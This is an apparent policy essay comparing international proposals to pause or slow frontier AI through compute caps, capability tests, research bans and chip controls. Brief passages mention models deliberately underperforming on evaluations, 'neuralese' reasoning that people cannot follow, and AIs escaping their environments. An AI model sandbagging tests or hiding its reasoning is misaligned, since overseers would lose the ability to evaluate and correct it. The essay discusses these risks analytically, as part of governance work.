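A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in one working day. Monthly inspections would be far too infrequent to catch this, so a low cap needs continuous monitoring wherever there are many chips.

Published estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Those are about 20 times and 500 times the MIRI cap. On a thousand H100s, GPT-4 would take about 19 months to train and Grok 4 almost 40 years.

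Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, was trained for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they performed at least 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were two and a half times as fast, which is plausible for newer chips, even a four-month run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP. These rough figures suggest that the frontier may already have reached the cap Aguirre proposed in early 2025, which was then above every existing model. Adopting his cap now might stop the next generation of models, whereas MIRI's would limit new training to the scale of models from well before GPT-4.

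### What a cap counts badly

The main advantage of a cap on training compute is that a developer can calculate the total before training starts and an inspector can check it against the number of chips. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail.

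Training computation can be a poor guide to a model's capability, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, but they count it among the near-frontier models of 2025. Ranking the two models by computation alone would suggest that GPT-4 was more capable. Better data and methods explain part of the discrepancy. Another part comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

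The MIRI definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so developers couldn't avoid the cap by changing methods. But the right number is hard to choose, because past experience of what 10²⁴ FLOP can produce comes mostly from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The same number of operations might add much more to a model's ability in mathematics or programming if a developer used them for reinforcement learning. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models helps with this. It would probably have blocked R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further. The rounded totals for the two models differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, and although figures this rough can't settle the matter, the true difference was probably more than 10²³.

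Reasoning at the time of use is harder to count. In 2024 OpenAI introduced its o-series models, which work through a problem at length before answering and tend to do better the longer they work. This work is inference, so a cap on training doesn't cover it, and a developer could get more out of a model by running it for longer without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues see the o-series as an early sign that their agreement may rely too heavily on limiting training. In late 2025 they thought the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments waited.

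Aguirre makes the most thorough attempt to count all the computation behind a model's output. His total includes the computation used to train the model, prepare its data and produce the output. If a developer distils a model, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, the small model's total includes the large one's. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, also adds to the total. Aguirre's total therefore covers computation that the MIRI text arguably leaves out, because that text defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which might not include generating the training material beforehand.

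He also caps the speed at which an AI system may run, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity, far more than a chatbot needs to answer a question. Together, the two caps would restrict a huge system that worked by itself for a long time. For each output, Aguirre also counts the computation behind all the earlier outputs it depends on, back to the last point where a person made a significant change. A system running at the speed limit without such a change would therefore use up its allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, or sooner once its training is included. The drawback is that developers would need reliable records of every ancestor of every model. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people inspect and discard, and a company could learn a lot from those.

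The definition of an operation can create a loophole. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, his cap would leave out most of the computation in a modern run. Scher and colleagues count operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, then take the higher figure.

### Rules about what a model can do

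*A Narrow Path* would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment in which they run, "unbounded" AIs whose limits nobody can establish in advance, and AIs that reach superhuman level at general tasks. It pairs these prohibitions with a licensing system. Scholefield and colleagues report that the plan's drafters, like other researchers, prefer training compute to parameter count as a trigger for regulation because compute is easier to monitor. The drafters also hope to find usable measures of the amount and quality of training data.

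ControlAI's later policy brief for the United States also prohibits certain capabilities, even in models too small to need a licence. A capability rule would forbid a dangerous system even if a developer found a way to build it with 10²¹ FLOP, an amount that the compute caps in the MIRI agreement and *Keep the Future Human* would allow.

Someone has to decide when a model breaks the rule, and the definitions make that difficult. ControlAI says AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". Aguirre asks which humans "human-level AI" refers to, and at which capabilities, and the same questions apply to ControlAI's wording. Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI, which it defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale meet that definition. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could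 plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. They avoid the problem by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the limits serve as the test.

Plan A relies on capability more heavily than any other plan, because the US and China keep raising the capability ceiling until they reach what Rodriguez and Cox call "top-expert-dominating AI". The account on Astral Codex Ten gives no number or list of tests, so it is unclear how an American and a Chinese inspector would settle a dispute about whether a new model had exceeded the ceiling. Both sides would at least have plenty of information, since frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give access to their models, according to an outside *Executive summary* of the scenario.

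Unlike a fixed cap, a moving ceiling adapts as training methods change and lets people use better models as they learn to handle them. But a model's capabilities become clear only after at least some of the training. The sensible response is to test at intervals during a run, as the Conditional Treaty would require, and to stop when the model gets close to the limit. The model could then exceed the limit only by what it gained between tests.

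Testing at intervals works only as well as the tests do. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help an amateur build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be able to help either. Cheap tests are therefore better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI helps non-experts with the steps towards a weapon.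 Such a trial would be persuasive but slow. Wrong answers also don't show that a model is incapable if it is deliberately underperforming, which becomes more of a worry as models become more capable.

Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence of safety, so an inconclusive test would count against the developer. This makes a capability rule much stricter, but nobody yet knows how to gather the evidence it requires.

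These weaknesses matter less the further a limit is set below the level of danger. The MIRI cap is low enough that misestimating a model's risk by a factor of a few might do no harm. Plan A's final ceiling is only two months from superintelligence on its authors' default trajectory, so its tests would have to be much more accurate. A low cap that triggers testing, with the power to stop a training run based on the results, seems safer than a cap or a ceiling alone. The middle band of the MIRI agreement already works roughly like this.

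### PauseAI and the GPT-4 yardstick

PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as the size above which its international agency would have to approve a training run. That would include models small enough to run on a laptop. PauseAI counts a general system as "more powerful than GPT-4", and so forbidden unless its safety is guaranteed, if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
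- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's.

The second condition is stricter than it looks. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts as more powerful than itself.

A common objection is that this demand belongs to a period when developers improved models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more data. Size and training compute tracked progress reasonably well then. The current version of the demand dates from October 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI released its first o-series model. Since then, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have become major sources of progress, and both can improve a model without pushing it over either numerical limit. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of 2025, has about 670 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which puts it under both limits.

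The best reply is that the third condition applies however a model gets its abilities. An official who expected R1 to beat GPT-4 could have refused permission on that ground alone. PauseAI also wants the agency to check models for dangerous capabilities before approving deployment, so the agency could still block a model that became dangerous only when it reasoned for a long time. The agency would also have power over small training runs, and developers could not escape it by moving most of the work into later training.

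This answers the objection, but the third condition depends on predicting capabilities before training, which the numerical conditions were supposed to make unnecessary. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI itself regards capabilities as hard to predict and the condition as possibly hard to enforce. The condition also sets the limit at GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it in 2026. Many much smaller models now outperform GPT-4, so the condition would stop almost any new general-purpose model that a company might want to train, though PauseAI may well welcome that.

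### Models already in use

Scher and colleagues deliberately let people keep the models they already have. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, which anyone can download and copy, so no authority could recall them. Large modifications are easier to prevent because they need many chips, so the plan separately limits them to 10²³ FLOP. For a model the size of Grok 4, that allows further training with one five-thousandth of the compute used in the original run.

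Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already possess. But that treaty named the warships its parties had to scrap, whereas the MIRI agreement bans new training above its cap and lets governments and companies keep existing models that are hundreds of times over it.

Miotti's treaty is much harsher. Its main article prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exception for those that already exist. Read literally, it would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 in 2023. Today, the many people who hold copies of large open models would be criminals if their governments enforced it through criminal law. Miotti may not have intended the ban to cover existing models, but a state that signed the treaty would be committing to that.

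Aguirre's cap exempted every model that existed when he proposed it, but his licensing rules would still apply to them. A model strong in any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need independent audits before deployment and a safety case, which is a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so it might need little of this, but the more autonomous models that companies have released since would need much more. For open models, he wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

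In another version of its brief, ControlAI proposes a licence for developers who build applications on an approved model. The regulator would grant it automatically unless the developer's modifications significantly increased the model's capabilities. This test avoids the arbitrary number in the MIRI rule, but someone has to measure the increase. The regulator could delete a system that broke the prohibitions and prosecute its developer.

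The other plans cover existing models in less detail. PauseAI's proposal requires approval for deployments but has no clause on models already on the market. The Conditional Treaty's provisions concern development and don't mention existing models either. Plan A allows inference to continue during its initial pause, so existing models would presumably stay in use, and the hardwired pause would let approved models run on the new chips.

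Leaving existing models alone is a reasonable compromise only while they are fairly safe. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference too. Scher and colleagues think this would also be necessary for a model that could largely automate AI research. They wrote their exemption for the models of 2025. Each year of delay adds more capable models to those it would cover, and a treaty signed after a dangerous model appeared could not include the same exemption.

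## What research is restricted

Several plans try to limit research as well as training, because algorithmic progress gradually weakens any fixed compute cap.

### How quickly a cap weakens

Suppose that a model needs C FLOP today, that the cap is K, and that better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by r every year. The model will fit under the cap after

years = log(C ÷ K) ÷ log(r).

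Grok 4's estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the MIRI cap of 10²⁴. If that gap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), it closes in log 500 ÷ log 3, or about 5.7 years.

Scher and colleagues use that rate of 3, which comes from research published in 2024. Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put it at about 6 in December 2025, with wide uncertainty, and an estimate from MIRI's own team is about 16. The last column below assumes H100s running at 40% of their full speed.

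| Efficiency gain per year | A model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today fits under 10²⁴ | A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today fits under 10²⁴ | Sixteen H100s can train the smaller model in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | after 5.7 years | after 6.3 years | after 7.1 years |
| 6 times | after 3.5 years | after 3.9 years | after 4.4 years |
| 16 times | after 2.2 years | after 2.5 years | after 2.8 years |

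The rate matters much more than the size of the original model, since doubling the size adds only three to eight months. The last column is the most worrying, because sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but not for long. With a sixfold annual gain, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP after five years, which is less than Google DeepMind used for AlphaFold. Even with a threefold annual gain, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

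Algorithmic progress should be slower under a halt, because much of it depends on large experiments that the halt would forbid. Some methods also show their value only at a scale that nobody would be allowed to reach. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If only the other tenth continued, the times in the first two columns would be ten times as long. A scenario author imagined a covert project that improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 in the decade after governments had dismantled the chip supply chain. At that rate, about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, the 500-fold gain would take between 13 and 27 years.

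But progress can also come in jumps well above the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. A commenter in the same discussion cites Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who thinks human-level AI will come from small experiments with toy models. If he is right, a halt on large training runs would do little to slow the research that matters most, and a cap could work for years and then fail with hardly any warning.

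### MIRI's list of forbidden research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no way around them. Their agreement restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI means superintelligence. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
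- ways of training a model outside monitored facilities, for instance across many small sites, or of evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities. The commentary extends the ban to algorithms used in inference, although the first item on the list mentions only training. A final text would need to resolve this discrepancy, because models now gain so much from reasoning for longer.

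A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent Banned research, and could not fund, teach, host or publish it. The articles don't assign the four kinds of restricted research to either class, so officials would decide later how much research the agreement stops.

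Those officials could also redraw the boundaries as the technology changed. In MIRI's earlier treaty draft, the head of the proposed agency could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. That is fast enough to respond to another advance like the transformer, but it also means a project could become illegal while researchers were halfway through it.

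Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because so few people are relevant. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. The group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics.

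US and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. They would track these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research. This last check seems especially useful because it could detect the results of secret research without anyone confessing to it.

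The draft includes some protections for researchers. Their home government could sit in on interviews, penalties would be proportionate, and anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. Reports to the agreement's council would leave out as much private information as possible. Scher and colleagues also want to keep researchers employed, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. They concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that the current course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will only persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The protections also depend heavily on the restraint of the governments doing the monitoring.

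The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a partial precedent in American law. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates free speech. A similar law for machine learning would be harder to defend because so much of the knowledge is already public.

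The ban's main weakness is that small projects may escape detection. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they admit that work on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

### Rules for AI researchers that are not human

*A Narrow Path* has a much narrower rule, which prohibits AI systems that improve other AI systems. This would prevent an intelligence explosion if governments could enforce it. But human researchers could still discover and publish better methods, so the cap would continue to weaken at roughly the current rate.

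The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary tools. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large companies said AI already wrote a substantial fraction of their code. An assistant that speeds up a training program has, in a sense, improved an AI. A strict reading would bar almost every AI engineer from using such tools, a far broader restriction than Anthropic's waiting period before using a new model for research. Under a loose reading, a laboratory could be almost fully automated as long as a person approved each change.

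PauseAI's main demand concerns training runs, but the group also suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms in the longer term. Its ban on models likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities would also cover very efficient models, but only if developers asked for approval, which somebody training one at home wouldn't do.

### Plan A's near-total publication

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that its second founding principle, after buying time, is total research transparency. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would do all their frontier training in special research data centres, and the public could see nearly all their code, algorithms and experiments immediately. The model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside the data centres, where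 no human could look at them directly.

Anyone could also buy computing time in these centres, run experiments on a half-trained model or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report. All outgoing data would go into a public database, and a limit of about one megabyte per second would make it hard to smuggle out the weights. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection could still copy a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in under twelve days. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that such a theft would take decades, so he must be assuming much larger models, or that a thief could hide only a tiny amount of data in a stream that everyone can read.

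Openness alone would probably speed up research, so the plan also has to slow it down. The US and China would regulate how fast companies' algorithms improved and steer companies towards gains from additional compute. The two governments could review a new design and agree to ban it. When they allowed better methods, they would favour ones that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks.

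The paper also predicts that publication would weaken the motive for dangerous research. Its example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text, so people can no longer follow its thinking. Each company now has a reason to explore this in case a rival does it first. If every company had to share its results immediately, a company that pursued neuralese would give up oversight for no lasting advantage.

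A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought this understated the advantage of being first. Another reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Publication can be a reward for researchers, as it is in universities, and companies have had to allow it to attract good ones.

A third participant doubted that regulators could restrict research effectively. In the participant's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the dataset also made the model smarter. The American institute responsible has 200 employees, who are busy with complaints about biased models and about a computing cluster in the ocean that harms fish. By the time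 the institute raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The participant guessed that such a system could slow progress by at most half. Halving the rate of progress would double the times in the first two columns of the table. At the sixfold rate, Grok 4's capabilities would then fit under the MIRI cap after about seven years.

Even a regulator that noticed the problem in time would need a way to resolve it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements about unsafe work short of threatening the other side's data centres, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Open research would let both governments see the same experiment, but they might still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

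The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total openness with two more secretive systems: a guarded site from which auditors release edited reports, and a sealed site whose researchers may not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The authors estimate, very roughly and without claiming expertise in security, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total openness, 47% from the guarded site and 14% from the sealed one. The guarded site would leak so much because researchers go home knowing the algorithms.

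A difference of 20 percentage points can have a large effect. Suppose legal projects became three times as efficient every year for five years, and a covert project received those shares of the progress. The covert project would become about 40 times as efficient under total openness, 13 times with the guarded site and twice with the sealed one. Plan A aims for slower progress than that, which would narrow the gap. It accepts this drawback because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

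### The argument over secrecy

By contrast, one commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion wants governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The commenter expects that if researchers continue to communicate freely, somebody will publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and controls on data centres would then come too late. The commenter argues that most technical progress of the last 200 years came from this kind of sharing, citing Google's decision to give away the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success.

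Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and companies' safety cases. He added that it is generally bad for the usual reasons, though he was open to a stricter plan if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm. The commenter answered that safety cases matter only if companies keep releasing new models, which the commenter would ban.

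The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised a different problem. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. Either could then run a superintelligence in secret, and the deal would survive only if each was frightened enough to hold back even though the other might be cheating. This is a good objection to the idea that shared secrecy makes a deal stable, but it doesn't show that publication would be safer, because publication would give the algorithm to both governments and everyone else. The commenter conceded most of this and defended secrecy only as a way to gain time.

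The best practical evidence for openness comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, with cooperation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify every question in advance by linking it to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to remove. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up as soon as more people saw it. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

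With total transparency, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which details would matter. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could point out violations as they happened. Cotra still calls the idea "a very tall order", because powerful companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the US would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

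Her experience also counts against a compromise in which companies publish their safety evidence but keep their training methods secret. Outsiders often need to know how developers trained a model to judge it, and that information also helps others build one.

### What would have to be true

The value of openness depends largely on whether companies are still building new frontier models. Under a halt like MIRI's, the public would have few new safety cases to examine, so secrecy would do less harm. Under Plan A, governments would repeatedly have to decide whether a more capable model was safe, and they would badly need critics who did not work for its developer. Kokotajlo and the commenter are therefore arguing mostly about whether to slow AI or stop it.

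The MIRI ban can work only if important advances need either many people or many chips, and if officials can recognise dangerous research before it succeeds. It doesn't have to stop every small group, because a ban on funding, teaching and publication would leave such groups with little to build on. *A Narrow Path* depends on human researchers making only slow progress for the 20 years it asks for. Even if they made training just 1.3 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, it would be between 100 and 10,000 times as efficient by the end of that period. The plan's licensing thresholds would have to fall accordingly, or its other prohibitions would have to catch what the thresholds missed.

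Plan A's research rules don't have to achieve as much because the plan is meant to finish sooner. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says there are easy ways to slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it entirely might take measures that look authoritarian, so he would accept a deadline. The plan still depends on regulators acting within months and on covert projects staying small even though they can read everyone else's research. The assumption about regulators seems weaker. Wrongly publishing an algorithm is also harder to correct than wrongly keeping it secret, because a government can't withdraw it afterwards. Governments could use Plan A's initial pause in training, which lasts about six months, to test their regulators before opening the laboratories to everyone.

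## What happens to the chips

A ban on training or research leaves AI chips in their owners' hands, so anyone who decided to break the ban could start training almost at once. The more detailed plans therefore include rules for the chips, both those already sold and those still to be made. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the power to restrain AI, judges that tracking production in a handful of factories is considerably easier than tracing chips already sold and distributed.

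### Registering and moving chips under the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that governments find and register every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents and house it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Most chips could therefore stay where they are, and governments would mainly need to register those buildings and let inspectors in. The chips that had to move would probably belong to universities and smaller companies, which could still use them remotely.

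One critic suggested raising the limit on exempt clusters to about 64 H100s, arguing that a group with that many would need roughly 50 years to train a frontier model, even with methods ten times as efficient. The drafters replied that they want to keep people below 10²⁴ FLOP, far short of the frontier. On their assumptions about chip speed, 64 H100s would reach that total in about six months, compared with two years for sixteen.

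Scher and colleagues would introduce the agreement in stages. Controlling new production early would make sense, since every month of unrestricted sales adds to the stock of chips that governments have to find. Factories could go on making AI chips, but the coalition would track each one from the factory to a monitored site and control exports of chips and of the inputs needed to make them. The number of chips could grow, but each new one would be little faster than the last because the agreement restricts research on better chips and better ways of making them.

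Some of the limits could be built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine tracing with hardware ceilings on computation and limits on how many chips an owner can link together. This would suit new chips better than old ones, which were not designed for such limits.

### Joint control and continued growth under Plan A

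Plan A also begins by controlling the supply of chips. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the US and China instruct the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do. The two governments then use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can inspect what the other is doing. New chips go straight from the factories to the whitesites.

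China's participation matters a great deal because Western governments could slow Chinese chip production by themselves but would have trouble stopping it. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes, but PauseAI notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make AI chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC's chips are about three years behind, and many come out faulty.

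The biggest difference from the MIRI agreement is that Plan A's governments want the stock of chips to grow. They limit that growth through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which governments fix the total and a country that wants more than its share must buy allowances from another. Rodriguez and Cox say nations use the system to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, since by then AIs do most of the work. The allowances also help preserve the balance of power. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in a decade.

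Growth in the legal chip stock also makes cheating less useful, because a covert project can copy published algorithms but not chips. Alexander says 1.5% of the world's chips might escape detection. Suppose a government hides that share when the deal begins. If the legal stock then grows a hundredfold, the hidden chips shrink to about 0.015% of the total. If better algorithms provide the same gain instead, the covert project still has 1.5% of the world's chips, and each does a hundred times as much. This is why the scenario slows algorithmic progress and lets hardware expand.

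### The hardwired pause

The October 2026 working paper proposes that the factories switch to making inference-only chips. Krueger (2026), one of its 26 authors, describes these chips in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* as useless for advancing the frontier "even if stolen, seized, or smuggled abroad".

In both training and inference, a chip passes data through the model's weights to produce an output. Training then works backwards from the errors to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and could be set up to run only approved models.

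The strictest version fixes the weights permanently in the chip's circuits, so they cannot be updated. The Toronto company Taalas already sells such a chip on a small scale. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, the company's HC1 contains Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B and can run no other. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and that the card it sits on draws about 200 watts. Nobody has published independent tests. The chip is fast because it does not have to move weights between memory and processor, a step that uses roughly 90% of the energy in current AI chips.

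A frontier model would be much harder to build this way. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. Companies also have little reason to etch a model into silicon when a better one will replace it within months. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove this objection, because approved models would stay current for years. But a dangerous flaw discovered later would be etched into the chips too. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. These could help correct a flaw, but they could also let a user weaken a safeguard, so regulators would have to decide which add-ons to allow.

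Making enough of the new chips would take time, and until then governments would need rules for the old ones. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would have to register the vast majority of existing chips and check that their owners had set them up to make training difficult. The start of a hardwired pause would therefore look much like the MIRI agreement. Krueger says the paper's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave a fifteenth as many unaccounted for as in Alexander's figure for Plan A.

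One way to make training difficult is to slow the connections between racks of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes per second with copper ones that carry 100 megabytes per second, or fitting devices that verify a limit as low as 100 kilobytes per second. Inference on text needs very little bandwidth. Google had roughly three million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month, which is about 6,000 tokens per second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, or about 25 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token.

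Training across many racks needs far more, because the racks have to keep agreeing on changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, sending one full set of changes would take:

| Connection speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second | 5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months |

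A large training run normally involves many thousands of these exchanges. Developers could compress the changes or send them less often, so the 100-megabyte limit might not stay effective for long. The stricter limit looks much safer, though it would hinder inference with images or video.

As production of the new chips increased, owners would retire the old ones. Some could go to "scientific preserves", which Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in Mint could exist with adequate cooperation. Researchers there would use training-capable chips under international supervision for declared and transparent work. A biologist, for example, might apply for time to train a large protein model. The preserves would need to be small, since a government that seized a large one would have a ready-made training centre.

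The paper's estimate of a decade or more depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Krueger says governments could do all this without "tanking" the US economy. His co-authors admit in Mint that the pause might fail without a thorough enough census of existing chips, and that inspectors would have to monitor the factories strictly. A factory that can make an inference-only chip can generally make a training chip too, so the monitoring would have to continue for as long as the pause did.

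### Compute overhang

If chips accumulate while an agreement limits their use, and the agreement then fails, the race resumes with much more computing power than before. People who write about AI policy call the accumulated capacity a compute overhang. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, compares it to "dry tinder".

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that, after a slowdown, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. How much faster that would make them depends on how well research can use the extra chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. The table applies this rule to the two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence on Plan A's default trajectory.

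| Compute when the deal fails | Pace of research | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as without a deal | 1 | 2 months |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 19 days |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 6 days |

These figures are very rough, but governments that had agreed to slow down because two months was too short would hardly welcome six days.

An overhang can also make the agreement less stable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stands still, it needs 12 months to catch up, and in that time the leader can discover the breach and respond. In the model, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. Deterring a breach then takes more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs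 more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. Cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and is never worthwhile if monitoring costs twice as much. If the countries match each other's safety research and verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the dates. A pause that lets hardware grow has to keep improving its monitoring, or respond faster, to stay as safe as it was at the beginning.

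### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A would make the growth in compute reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed, returning the world roughly to where it was before the deal. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It resembles a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which rival states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

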